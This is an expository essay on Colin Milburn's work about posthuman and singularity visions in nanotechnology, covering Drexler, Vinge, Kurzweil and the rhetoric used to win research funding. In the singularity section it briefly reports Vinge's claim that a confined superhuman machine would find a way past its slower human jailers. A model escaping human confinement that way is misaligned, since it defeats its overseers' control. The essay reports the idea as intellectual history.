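# Colin Milburn on posthuman and singularity visions in nanotechnology

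## Milburn's texts and the visions they study

Colin Milburn, a scholar of literature and science at the University of California, Davis, wrote an essay in 2002 and a book in 2008 about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Both texts study forecasts that developed around the field from the 1980s on. In these forecasts, machines the size of molecules would rebuild the human body and end ageing, minds would move into computers, and a "singularity" would arrive, beyond which nobody today can predict anything. Milburn doesn't make or defend these forecasts, but he argues that such pictures of the future are part of how nanotechnology works, and that the field has existed in symbiosis with science fiction throughout its history.

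UC Davis' page *Colin Milburn* lists him as Distinguished Professor and Gary Snyder Chair in Science and the Humanities, with appointments in English, science and technology studies, and cinema and digital media. He studied at Stanford and then at Harvard, where, according to UC Davis, he finished his doctorate in 2005, three years after the essay came out. He works as a literary critic, reading research articles and engineering textbooks alongside novels, comics and films, and asks where an idea came from and what effects it has once people believe it. Physics Today's *Mondo Nano*, a review of his second book on the subject (2015), warned physicists that his profession "isn't about judging the truth of nanotechnological hypotheses".

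### The essay and the book

"Nanotechnology in the Age of Posthuman Engineering: Science Fiction as Science" first appeared in 2002 in the journal *Configurations*. The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, who had attacked the idea of a mind without a body in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), reprinted it in *nanoculture*, a collection she edited to accompany an exhibition at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. In her introduction, Hayles (2004) called nanotechnology "a potent cultural signifier", poised between fact and fiction. *The Cybercultures Reader* reprinted the essay in 2007. Milburn then revised it as the first chapter of his book and reversed the subtitle, which could be read as a compliment to novelists, to "Science as Science Fiction", a claim about scientists.

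In *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike*, an otherwise careful review of the book, Raulerson (2011) wrongly says the chapter first appeared in Hayles's collection. The chapter's actual, earlier date matters a little because it puts Milburn's argument three years before Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which brought much of this material to a general audience.

The book itself, Milburn (2008), in *Nanovision*, has an introduction and four chapters:

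- "The Singularity of Nanovision", the introduction, describes the way of seeing that gives the book its title: forecasters set a limit between the present and the future and then claim to pass through it.
- "Nanotechnology in the Age of Posthuman Engineering" is the revised essay, on how writing about nanotechnology tries and fails to keep science and science fiction apart.
- "Small Worlds: Beyond the Limits of Fabrication" turns to the scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can both image single atoms and move them, and to the science fiction that imagined such tiny worlds beforehand.
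- "The Horrors of Goo: Molecular Abjection and the Domestication of Nanotechnology" takes up gray goo, the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines escape control and consume their surroundings.
- "Nano/Splatter: Disintegrating the Postbiological Body" sets nanoscience beside "splatterpunk", a gory branch of horror fiction, and finds in both a body torn apart and put back together as machinery.

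### Assemblers

Much of what Milburn reads leads back to the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler wrote that all technology so far had handled atoms in bulk. A flint-knapper removes billions of trillions of them at a blow, and a chip-maker still throws them at a crystal surface in "unruly herds". Drexler proposed a way to place atoms one at a time, a possibility the physicist Richard Feynman had raised in his 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Some readers mistake that after-dinner talk for Feynman's Nobel speech, but he won the prize six years later.

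Drexler's route starts from the living cell, where programmable molecular machines already exist. A ribosome, for example, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and builds a protein to match. Engineers would first learn to design their own proteins, then use them to build machines that grip a large molecule, position a small one against it and bond the two. These protein machines would build successors from tougher materials, either ceramic, metal or diamond, which could survive heat, acid and vacuum. The second-generation machines, called assemblers, would bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern. They could therefore build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", in Drexler's words, including more assemblers. He expected the results to sweep the world within ten to fifty years. The whole programme is usually called molecular nanotechnology, and it goes well beyond the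 nanoscale materials science that most laboratories practise.

Drexler again turned to biology to answer the objection that heat would shake such machines to pieces. The copying machinery in some cells works at body temperature and makes fewer than one error in a hundred billion operations, because it proofreads. To the objection that quantum uncertainty would blur the parts, he replied that it blurs electrons far more than whole atoms, whose heavy nuclei hold a fairly definite position. He thought evolution had never produced an assembler because life cannot shut down to replace its protein machinery with something better.

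The appeal to the cell shows that small clusters of atoms can behave as controlled machines, but not that soft protein machines can build stiff diamond ones, and everything later depends on this step. Forty years on, molecular technology has kept improving, but through wet, chemical methods, and Drexler's rigid general-purpose builder remains a proposal.

A passage in the book's foreword bears directly on Milburn's thesis. In it, the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky asked who had predicted technology best in the past, and answered with a list of science fiction writers from Jules Verne to Arthur C. Clarke.

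### The end of ageing

Minsky's foreword also shows how quickly the argument moved from factories to bodies. Atom-stacking machines could make devices smaller than a cell, which could travel along the capillaries, enter cells and repair them. The next step was reversing "the ravages of age". Drexler had already presented this idea to a friendly audience at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe in May 1985. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler, 1985) described a technology that would let people "live indefinitely in perfect health". Drexler insisted that he had not started from that wish, but had reached the idea by asking, as an engineer, what would become possible.

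The argument that ending ageing requires such exotic technology starts from Drexler's view that disease and decay are atoms in the wrong arrangement. The molecules in our tissues "slide into disorder, first destroying health, then life itself". On this view, drugs cannot put the molecules back in order. They only prompt the body to heal itself, so they cannot repair damage that exceeds what the body can heal. Cryonics Archive's *Cell Repair Technology* compares such treatment to maintaining a car with fuel additives alone. (Cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, so its supporters had an obvious interest in molecular repair.) Repairing the body would instead require devices small enough to work inside a cell, able to handle single molecules and equipped with a computer to direct them. Because the damage is in every tissue, it would take an enormous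 number of these devices, and only machines that can copy themselves seemed likely to supply so many at a bearable cost.

Drexler then had to show that a cell would tolerate the treatment. In *Cell Repair Machines II*, Drexler (1985) pointed out that organelles, the working parts of a cell, move about inside it, so machinery can too. Biologists push needles into cells to operate on chromosomes, and the cells sometimes survive. Enzymes already recognise molecules, take them apart and put them together. He concluded that if a computer is added to orchestrate the work, "then it seems you have everything necessary to repair cells".

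Each item on the list is sound biology. Most of the difficulty is in coordinating them, because the computer would need a molecule-by-molecule description of a healthy version of the particular cell before it could correct anything. Freitas (2002), in *Dechronification*, later listed three jobs for nanorobots in every tissue cell: clear out accumulated toxins, replace damaged chromosomes, and mend persistent structural damage. Doing this once would lower a person's biological age, and repeating it regularly would keep it there. The underlying analogy came earlier, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Its *Cell Repair Machines III* (1988) said that medicine would repair the body as completely as a mechanic now repairs "any conventional machine".

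### Uploading

Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a mind to a computer by copying the structure of the brain. The idea is that if a body is an arrangement of atoms, a mind may also be an arrangement that can be copied. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known description in *Mind Children* (1988). In his account, a robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient, measures the top layer of brain tissue and writes a program that behaves just as that layer does. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation and check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty and the person is running on the machine.

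Any version of this has to begin with a scan of the brain. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons, joined by many trillions of connections that are far too fine and densely packed for an instrument outside the skull to trace. Drexler's scheme included the disassembler, a tool that takes an object apart a few atoms at a time and records what it removes. He introduced it as a way to analyse things and make perfect copies of them, but it could also scan a brain. Kurzweil preferred a method that would keep the patient alive. In his chapter on the brain, he discussed scanning with nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries and read the neurons from close by.

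After the scan, someone has to reconstruct the network of neurons and supply a working model of each type. This work is neuroscience and software, and small machines help only by delivering the data. The copy then needs a computer to run on. Drexler estimated that a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide, together with a billion bytes of storage, would fit into a box the size of a bacterium, and that electronic versions would be much faster. How badly an upload would need such hardware depended on how much a neuron computes. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which could leave computers of the time short by a factor of ten billion.

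Uploading depends less on molecular nanotechnology than cell repair does. A laboratory could in principle cut a preserved brain into thin slices, photograph them under powerful microscopes and use software to trace the wiring. This method needs no nanomachines, but the patient must already be dead. Better equipment would not settle whether the copy would be conscious or would be the same person, and transhumanists disagree about both questions.

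### The singularity

Milburn's introduction borrows the word "singularity" from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create minds of greater than human intelligence. He presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 and published a slightly changed version in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter. He named four ways such minds might arise. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on better computer hardware, and based on its steady progress, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

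This creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds make faster progress, including the design of still smarter minds at shorter and shorter intervals. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added that people living before it can no more foresee what comes after than an animal can foresee human affairs. He reported that the first to notice this were writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real technology and felt "an opaque wall across the future". Milburn emphasizes this wall, which he thinks the forecasters put up themselves.

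Vinge accepted that machine intelligence might prove impossible, in which case hardware performance curves would flatten out in the early 2000s. But he thought that if the singularity was possible at all, competition would make it unavoidable. Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge disagreed, comparing such a machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would find a way out.

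Nanotechnology is not on Vinge's list of four, but others connected it to the singularity, mostly through hardware. Treder (2008), in *Vinge's Singularity*, reasoned that if a molecular factory could build supercomputers the size of a grain of sand and link millions of them, they would provide enough computing power for a brute-force approach to superintelligence, though he added that this left the software unexplained.

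The inventor Kurzweil (2005) combined these ideas into a single timetable in *The Singularity Is Near*, which treats genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he mainly means artificial intelligence) as three overlapping revolutions. Nanobots in the bloodstream would take over the work of blood, heart and digestion. Others in the brain would create virtual realities from inside the nervous system and extend thought. *Coming soon (or not)*, a sceptical post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, quotes Kurzweil's forecast that within 25 years machines would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" and then far exceed it. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times greater than all the human intelligence of his own day. He also traced his faith in ideas to the Tom Swift Jr. adventures,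 which he discovered at age eight.

### The extropians

These authors knew one another's work first-hand. In his acknowledgements, Kurzweil thanks Moravec, Freitas and the philosopher Max More for checking his manuscript, and Drexler for a dialogue. More belonged to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death. Its members hope to become posthuman, meaning enhanced beyond the human. Hayles and Milburn also use the word to mean the end of the idea of a bounded, self-possessed human subject. In 1988 More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the journal *Extropy*, its title coined as the opposite of entropy, and a libertarian circle, the extropians, formed around it. More gave the extropians five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.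 He later replaced the last, a free-market idea, with "open society".

Many people in the 1990s first met these ideas on the extropians' mailing list, where nanotechnology and the singularity blended together. One subscriber wrote to a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, telling him that he had seen only its "materialist Utopia aspect" and had missed the more powerful part. The letter, *Nanotechnology*, makes the argument with arithmetic. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, a machine that has doubled in speed does eighteen months' work in nine, so the next doubling takes nine months. The one after that takes four and a half, and the series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … never exceeds 36. On this reckoning, the curve of computing power becomes vertical three years after machines match human researchers.

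The sum is correct, but it assumes that only thinking time delays the next computer. A chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think. An assembler that could make a new machine as soon as someone had designed it would remove most of that delay.

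## Nanowriting and its influence on research

The extropian's three-year calculation holds only if something like an assembler exists by then. Milburn noticed how often writers treat the assembler's arrival as certain, in scientific journals as well as on enthusiasts' mailing lists. He coined the word "nanowriting" for popular and professional texts that place each new experiment inside a story about the field's development. Readers already know the story's expected ending, in which machines too small to see perform surgery in the bloodstream and garbage is turned into gourmet meals.

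One of his examples is a phrase about the technical advances still required "for the full potential of nanotechnology to be realized". If an author has reported a modest result, such as a new way to attach one molecule to another, "still required" makes it a step toward that potential. "The full potential" presupposes that the potential exists and that readers know what it is. The phrase leaves open only how long realizing it will take, although nobody has argued that it can be realized. Another of Milburn's examples fits his argument less well. It concerns efforts that, if they "pan out", "could help researchers make everything from tiny pumps" for drugs to materials that heal themselves. The sentence hedges twice, and Milburn ignores both hedges when he writes that such authors see the outcome as "already inevitable".

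A passage in MIT Technology Review is a strong example of nanowriting. Its writer introduces some large claims by Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, by saying "These are no ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist.'" A few lines later, the writer explains that moving single atoms was long confined to science fiction, and that new instruments have "begun to turn these fantasies into scientific reality". Milburn built his argument on this combination of dismissing futurists and presenting research as the realization of their fantasies.

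### The case for "science (fiction)"

The argument begins with critics who called the field science fiction. In *Waiting for Breakthroughs*, a news story for *Scientific American*, Stix (1996) wrote of "nanoists" and their "prophecy", and compared Drexler's work to the romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. In a letter published by the Foresight Institute, an angry reader complained that Stix had likened people at a nanotechnology conference to acolytes and the field to cargo cult science, Feynman's phrase for work that copies the outward forms of science. The Foresight Institute's *Special issue of Scientific American devoted to nanotech* (2001) quotes the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who called the assembler "more appealing as metaphor than as reality". Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, thought science-fiction expectations had carried some nanoscientists away, and advised the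 rest to distance themselves from the giggle factor.

Milburn then turns to nanotechnology's defenders, who responded by attacking science fiction. Drexler complained in *Engines of Creation* that novelists fake their science, and that fuzzy thinkers then reject serious proposals along with the bogus ones. Smalley believed in nanotechnology but not in assemblers, and in 2001 he explained in *Scientific American* why self-replicating nanomachines would not work. Yet he had also echoed *Star Trek* in a US government brochure, calling nanotechnology "the builder's final frontier". The Foresight Institute also drew on science fiction. Its *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, a chronology of its quarrel with the magazine over Stix's story, lists technical rebuttals by Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, followed by an editorial from the science fiction magazine *Analog*.

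Milburn concludes that the boundary between science and science fiction cannot last if the people who defend it keep moving ideas across it. He proposes the label "science (fiction)" for a field in which the two are inseparable.

To explain how a field could be both at once, Milburn borrows from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who used "simulation" for a copy that has no original. Baudrillard described a map that comes before the territory, which people then make to match. The assembler fits this idea rather well. Designers have drawn, animated and modelled assemblers although none exists, and their pictures guide people who hope to build one. The quarrel with *Scientific American* provides a good example. In April 1997 the magazine's website praised supercomputer simulations, made at NASA's Ames Research Center, of gears built from carbon nanotubes. The article concluded that research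 was "demonstrating that such things are possible", although the researchers had demonstrated only a model of a gear.

Still, engineers have always drawn things before making them, and nobody thinks an unbuilt bridge is science fiction. The difference Milburn needs is one of degree, since a bridge designer relies on tested steel, while the designer of an assembler relies on parts that exist only in other models.

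### The Vector reviewer's objections

Vector's *Reading List*, a column in the magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, criticized Milburn's argument on several points, beginning with his use of a quotation from Stix. Milburn quotes Stix as calling nanowriting a "subgenre of science fiction" that damages the science's public image. The reviewer reprinted the paragraph containing the phrase, from Stix's later article *Little Big Science* (2001). In it, Stix was fairly kind, suggesting that "books about Drexlerian nanotechnology", taken as a subgenre of science fiction and not as literal prediction, might draw teenagers into science as *Star Trek* does. He also pointed readers to a companion piece on novelists, Scientific American's *Shamans of Small*, in which Kathleen Ann Goonan says that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1990 contributed to her first novel.

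The reviewer takes Stix to mean novels like Goonan's. Stix's wording could also cover Drexler's own books, and a contributor to the Foresight Institute's site read it that way at the time. On either reading, Milburn has put a favorable phrase into a critical sentence. He has also extended it from Drexler's circle to everything he calls nanowriting, including journal articles. The quotation doesn't support the premise, but the premise still holds because, as the reviewer grants, Stix did think that the field's rhetoric obscured its real work.

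Milburn also makes a shorter, weaker argument for his conclusion. He writes that science fiction assumes some break with current scientific thought that transforms the world. Since nanowriters describe a world transformed by nanomachines, he concludes that nanowriting "falls into the domain of science fiction". The reviewer replies, "No, it doesn't." A text can share a feature with science fiction without being science fiction, and to show more than a shared feature Milburn would have to compare examples of each. The essay analyzes several articles about nanotechnology but no stories. (The book discusses many, and the reviewer for Times Higher Education complained about its "protracted synopses of science fiction".) Drexler would also deny that nanowriting assumes a break with current science, since he argues that assemblers violate no law of nature.

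The most serious charge is that Milburn confuses how nanotechnology is presented with how it is practiced. The reviewer points out that he draws on general commentary about the field's prospects and lists celebrated laboratory results "in no particular order", as though it didn't matter which had made the next one possible. This complaint is fair wherever Milburn draws conclusions about the science from how people describe it.

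In *The Nanomeme Syndrome*, the nanoscientist Gimzewski and the artist Vesna point out that at the atomic scale there is nothing to see. Instruments probe a surface, and researchers turn the readings into a picture through complex and approximate interpretation. They think this work needs visualisation and narrative more than other sciences do, and they add that many of the field's images aren't based on data and draw a good deal on science fiction. If they are right, some storytelling is part of the practice, though a bad illustration doesn't make the measurements themselves fictional.

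### Feynman and "Waldo"

Milburn also tries to show that fiction was part of nanotechnology from the start. In Robert Heinlein's story "Waldo" (1942), an inventor builds mechanical hands that copy the movements of his own, and uses them to make and work smaller sets. Feynman proposed much the same thing in a 1959 talk. An operator's "master" hands would control several smaller "slave" hands, which would build and control still smaller ones, until the last could handle very small pieces of matter in very large quantities. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008) reports that Feynman's friend Al Hibbs had told him about Heinlein's story shortly before he wrote the talk. Milburn goes further and describes the whole talk as "a series of science fiction stories". Feynman admitted five times in the talk that he did not know how to do something, and added that no law of physics forbade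 it.

Given Hibbs's involvement, Feynman probably owed the idea of the mechanical hands to Heinlein, but not everything else in the talk. For example, Feynman described in some detail how to write letters 25,000 times smaller than normal with an electron microscope, and writing with an electron beam later became routine. But when he returned to the subject in 1983, he said of the mechanical hands, "I doubt that that's a sensible technique."

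Even if Feynman took more from Heinlein than this, it would matter to nanotechnology only if nanotechnologists had read Feynman. Toumey, an anthropologist at the University of South Carolina, searched the *Science Citation Index* and found three citations of Feynman's talk in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. The yearly count did not reach double figures until 1992. By then researchers had invented the scanning tunnelling microscope and the related atomic force microscope, and had used the scanning tunnelling microscope to push single atoms into place.

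He also wrote to the people responsible. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for the first of those microscopes, said Feynman's talk had influenced the work "not whatsoever". His co-inventor, Gerd Binnig, had never read it. Don Eigler, who moved the atoms, had read it years earlier and admired it, but said it had not affected the technical side of his work. Four other leading nanoscientists, including Whitesides, also said the talk had not influenced their research.

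Toumey acknowledges that citations are a crude measure of influence. The index missed a 1979 article in *Physics Today* that praised the talk warmly, and Drexler learned of the talk from that article. A correspondent at Caltech told Toumey that the talk's influence had spread through conversation, which Toumey found credible but almost impossible to verify. The Caltech physicist Michael Roukes had written that the talk "profoundly inspired" two decades of his research. In 1985 two Stanford researchers, Thomas Newman and Fabian Pease, shrank the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* to Feynman's specification and won a thousand-dollar prize he had offered at the end of the talk. The talk therefore had some early influence, but it was small and patchy.

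This evidence weakens the idea that Heinlein influenced laboratory research through Feynman, but it supports Milburn's account of the rhetoric. Whitesides told Toumey that most people came to the field for their own reasons and then "leaned on Feynman as part of their justification". President Clinton did so in 2000, when he quoted Feynman's talk at Caltech while presenting his plans for a national nanotechnology programme. The talk became a founding text in retrospect, as happens in much nanowriting.

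### A narrower claim

López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, adopted part of Milburn's argument but left out its most controversial claim, that nanotechnology is science fiction. He said explicitly that he was not questioning anyone's scientific credentials. He argued that the field's advocates use a device from the genre that critics call the novum, a single invention or change, with some scientific logic behind it, from which an author derives the rest of an imagined world. Such a world is convincing because everything in it follows from the novum, and it hardly matters whether the novum itself is possible.

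López applied this analysis to two texts. In *Engines of Creation*, the novum is the assembler. Drexler's history of technology starts with the flint-knapper and makes the assembler look like the next in a long series of inventions. Drexler ends the book with great-grandchildren asking what life was like "before the Breakthrough".

The other text is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, the report of a workshop that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored in 2001. Its editors were Mihail Roco, the engineer who led the US government's nanotechnology programme, and William Sims Bainbridge. Its novum is the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. One contributor predicts that intelligent machines will "eradicate poverty". Others propose a device called the Communicator, and plan to explore brain-to-brain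 links. Roco and Bainbridge imagine humanity becoming "like a single distributed and interconnected 'brain'". López remarks that this edges towards science fiction even by Drexler's standards.

He thinks the device does harm because it treats too much of the future as already decided. If the future is inevitable, there are few ethical questions left to discuss. If the invention will bring peace and plenty, opposing it looks almost immoral, and social scientists are left to calm the public. In his view, novelists avoid this problem because they use an imagined future to think about the present, whereas the nanotechnologists mistake theirs for a forecast.

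López compares only two texts, which he chose for their influence and not as typical of the field, but they are enough to support his claim. His comparison weakens the usual defence that the extravagance was all Drexler's, because a senior federal official put his name to the convergence report. The Vector column much preferred López to Milburn, and its entry on López's paper told readers to forget Milburn's article.

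### Dreams and budgets

Milburn makes a stronger claim than López. In the essay he argues that the visions did more than any laboratory result to win nanotechnology its funding, and that the field secured "its professional future by combining fantastic speculation with concerted attacks on science fiction".

In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian W. Patrick McCray (2005) examines how advocates promoted the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Clinton announced in 2000. Within a few years it had raised federal spending on nanotechnology to almost a billion dollars a year. McCray agrees with Milburn up to a point, writing that utopian predictions "helped spur lawmakers to allocate billions of dollars". He traces Washington's interest back to June 1992, when Drexler told a Senate hearing chaired by Al Gore that building things molecule by molecule would be cleaner and more efficient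 than any existing method of manufacture. Gore was delighted, and brought up Feynman's talk himself.

But McCray also found more ordinary motives. Lawmakers were worried about foreign competition, and some of their reasons for funding science were left over from the Cold War. Drexler's testimony suited an audience interested in the environment and the economy rather than immortality. Roco took over the campaign in the mid-1990s and, according to McCray, set out to rid the subject of exaggerated claims and make it respectable. He chaired the nanotechnology working group of the NSTC, the White House council that coordinates federal science. The campaign's best-known numbers, a trillion-dollar world market by 2015 and some two million workers, came from science managers.

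Roco's market forecasts were visions too, and in Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* he calls nanotechnology "a real revolution" in how people build things. Milburn's term covers these forecasts as well as Drexler's assemblers, and on that broad definition his claim that visions won the funding is plausible. McCray's evidence suggests that forecasts of assemblers and remade bodies, taken alone, played a supporting part. He sees Drexler's group as at the front of a wave that ended up funding "more conventional and staid research programs". His later book *The Visioneers* (2013) uses its title for people who combine a sweeping picture of the future with engineering studies and tireless promotion, and Drexler is one of his main examples. The workshop behind the convergence report met a year after the initiative got its money, so the report can't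 have helped to win it.

Congress included some of the wilder visions in the nanotechnology act that President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The act requires the programme to consider societal concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. This is close to Vinge's subject, and it became part of federal law two years before Kurzweil's book. Congress listed these uses as concerns alongside ethics and the environment, not as research goals.

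The act also ordered a study of molecular self-assembly as a manufacturing method. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined Drexler's proposal in its review of the initiative. Its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, neither endorsed the idea nor ruled it out. The committee found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and it recommended funding experiments to test the models. The initiative mostly paid for materials, electronics and instruments. If visions of assemblers had steered its budget in any detail, one would expect an assembler programme by then.

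### In the laboratory

The influence is harder to find in laboratory research. The clearest case Toumey found is the protein designer Carl Pabo, who called Drexler's first technical paper, published in 1981, "a key source of my motivation" in thinking about how to design new proteins. Pabo's own 1983 article followed Drexler's suggestions in some detail. Another protein designer, William DeGrado, also cited the paper but said he had found it only after starting his work. The biochemist Christof Niemeyer, who builds small structures out of DNA, cited it nine times in seven years, usually on the first page, as an early statement of the general idea. Such citations may be little more than a courtesy. All of this work is wet chemistry with biological molecules, which came before diamond machinery in Drexler's proposed route.

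Smalley became Drexler's fiercest opponent, yet he acknowledged that *Engines of Creation* had prompted his active interest in nanotechnology, and he gave copies to influential people at his university. He went on to direct a $33 million centre for nanoscale science there. The book evidently drew him into the field without convincing him of its central idea, a kind of influence that citation counts would not capture.

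Most of the scientists Toumey questioned distanced themselves from Drexler. Rohrer knew of no respectable researcher whom Drexler had influenced, and Eigler said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best". These scientists had reputations to protect, so they may have understated his influence. One of them, Stan Williams, nevertheless described an effect. Williams, who founded a research group at Hewlett-Packard, said that he had spent some fifteen years distancing himself from Drexler. He named the group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology", and accepted the word later only because the public was already using it.

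## The singularity as a limit set by nanotechnology's own forecasts

Milburn's introduction to *Nanovision* is about a problem that nanotechnology's forecasters faced. They believed that molecular nanotechnology was certain to come, but also that it would change the world too much for anyone living now to describe the result. Williams had an easier problem, since he could distance his laboratory from Drexler by choosing another name for it.

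### The conceptual singularity

In *Looking Forward*, the first chapter of a 1991 book hosted on the Foresight Institute's website, Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit promise to explain why they consider molecular manufacturing "almost inevitable". The usual argument for inevitability is competition, since any country or company that held back would lose to a rival that didn't. Milburn takes his version from Vinge, who attributed the coming change to people's "natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology".

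The forecasters expect so much to change that they believe nobody can describe the result. If assemblers could rebuild bodies, brains and factories, words such as "work", "death" and "person" might stop meaning what they mean today, and a description that relied on them would be wrong. In *Nanotechnology and visions of the future (part 2)* (2007), Richard Jones, of the blog Soft Machines, reported this belief among transhumanists, who expect accelerating change to reach a point where the future is "literally inconceivable" and regard the acceleration as a moral duty.

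Milburn argues that this limit comes from the forecasts themselves. The forecasters assume that nanotechnology will change everything, including the ideas they would need to describe that future. In a passage that Raulerson quotes, Milburn writes that nanotechnology's potential seems "so imperative" that its future is "already inevitable", and "so vast" that the same future is "uncertain and indeterminate". He calls the result a "conceptual singularity". Hayles summarizes the argument in an endorsement of the book: "because the future is transformed, we cannot see it at all."

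Vinge used "singularity" to mean an event, the creation of minds greater than ours, which he allowed might never happen. Kurzweil forecast a similar event for 2045. Milburn's conceptual singularity, by contrast, already exists, because it is a feature of how people think and write about nanotechnology. It would exist even if nobody ever built an assembler, and nothing that happens in 2045 can confirm or refute it. Readers can test Milburn's claim by checking whether the forecasts really combine certainty with blindness.

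The philosopher Robert Sparrow found a related pattern in the same kind of rhetoric. In *Revolutionary and familiar, inevitable and precarious*, he observes that when regulation is in question, advocates call these technologies inevitable, which would make rules useless. Yet they also say the benefits depend on more research money and new laws. Sparrow's examples support Milburn's reading, but they suggest a more ordinary explanation for it, that people pick whichever claim helps their argument at the time.

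Being certain that the singularity will come doesn't strictly contradict being unable to foresee what it will bring. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how. But forecasters do contradict themselves when they call the future indescribable and then describe it in detail, including the nanobots in people's capillaries.

### Nanovision

Milburn calls this habit nanovision. He defines it as "a perceptual apparatus endemic to the era of nanotechnology", which works by "fabricating barriers only to tunnel through them". The Times Higher Education reviewer quoted a longer version of the definition and complained that most of the book was "similarly obscure".

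In Milburn's account, forecasters set a limit that separates the present from the future, or the human from the posthuman. Whatever lies beyond the limit then looks utterly different, and so worth reaching. The forecasters then claim to see past it, often by proposing to change the observer. Kurzweil, whom Milburn quotes at the start of the book, expected "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence", and a merged mind might well understand what ours can't. The limit is therefore useful to forecasters because it gives their readers a reason to become posthuman.

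"Tunnel" is a pun on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which Milburn calls the material embodiment of nanovision. In this instrument, a sharp metal needle hangs a few atoms' width above a surface. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, which lets them pass a barrier they don't have the energy to climb over. Lutz and Gross (2020) explain in *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms* that moving the needle one atomic diameter closer makes the resulting current a hundred times stronger. As the needle sweeps back and forth, a control system raises and lowers it to keep the current steady. A computer turns the needle's path into a contour map in which single atoms appear as bumps.

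The same needle can move an atom. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM, who published their result in 1990, put xenon atoms on a nickel surface. Xenon clings to a surface only weakly, so they cooled the nickel to four degrees above absolute zero to keep the atoms in place. When they brought the needle close enough to an atom, its pull dragged the atom sideways to a chosen spot. They typed commands at a personal computer for 22 hours straight to spell "IBM" with 35 atoms, in letters five nanometres tall. They then used the same microscope that had built the letters to take the picture that made the experiment famous.

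In Raulerson's strong wording, the microscope "makes the world it sees". It appeals to Milburn because he thinks nanotechnology's forecasts work in the same way, and that people begin to bring about a world of assemblers by picturing it.

That goes too far as an account of the microscope. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first one in 1981 to map surfaces, years before Eigler used one to write with atoms, and an ordinary scan is useful because it leaves the atoms where they were. The same tip can image atoms or move them, though early users found it hard to keep the two apart. In Chemistry World's *Atomic manipulation*, the researcher Phaedon Avouris recalls noticing changes in the surfaces he was scanning and realising, after careful experiments, that "we were actually inducing these movements of atoms".

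The comparison with forecasts is even looser. A needle moves an atom by force, but a forecast has an effect only if it persuades people, and they can ignore it. Most of the scientists Toumey questioned said they had ignored Drexler.

Forecasters also have to add a great deal to what the logo demonstrated. Eigler and Schweizer placed one atom about every 38 minutes, and a gram of carbon contains some fifty thousand billion billion atoms. Lutz and Gross describe what researchers have since made by this method, including a magnetic memory bit of twelve iron atoms and a ring of eighteen carbon atoms that chemists had argued about for years. These achievements are still laboratory structures, a long way from a factory. In a short piece for the *Observer*, reprinted on Soft Machines, Jones called the logo "a graphic symbol of the potential" of nanotechnology. He went straight on to Kurzweil's forecast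 that the field would let us make any product virtually for free, and said that he was not expecting a singularity himself. In moving from 35 atoms to free goods within two sentences, Jones was reporting nanovision rather than engaging in it.

### Whether this way of seeing is new

Milburn argues that the microscope abolishes the distance between the observer and the thing observed, because the operator has to touch atoms to arrange them. In a review for the journal *Science as Culture*, Jennifer Tomomitsu questions whether that distance ever existed, and so whether nanotechnology has changed seeing at all. Scholars such as Donna Haraway and Karen Barad had already argued that all seeing is embodied, meaning that it depends on a particular body, instruments and place. On this view, nanotechnology only makes it easier to notice that observers were already entangled with what they observe.

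She is probably right about the novelty, since a biologist who stains a cell to see it under an ordinary microscope also alters it. But Milburn can give up the claim of novelty and lose little. His argument about forecasts depends on how people describe the future, so it would hold even if every instrument in history had disturbed what it showed.

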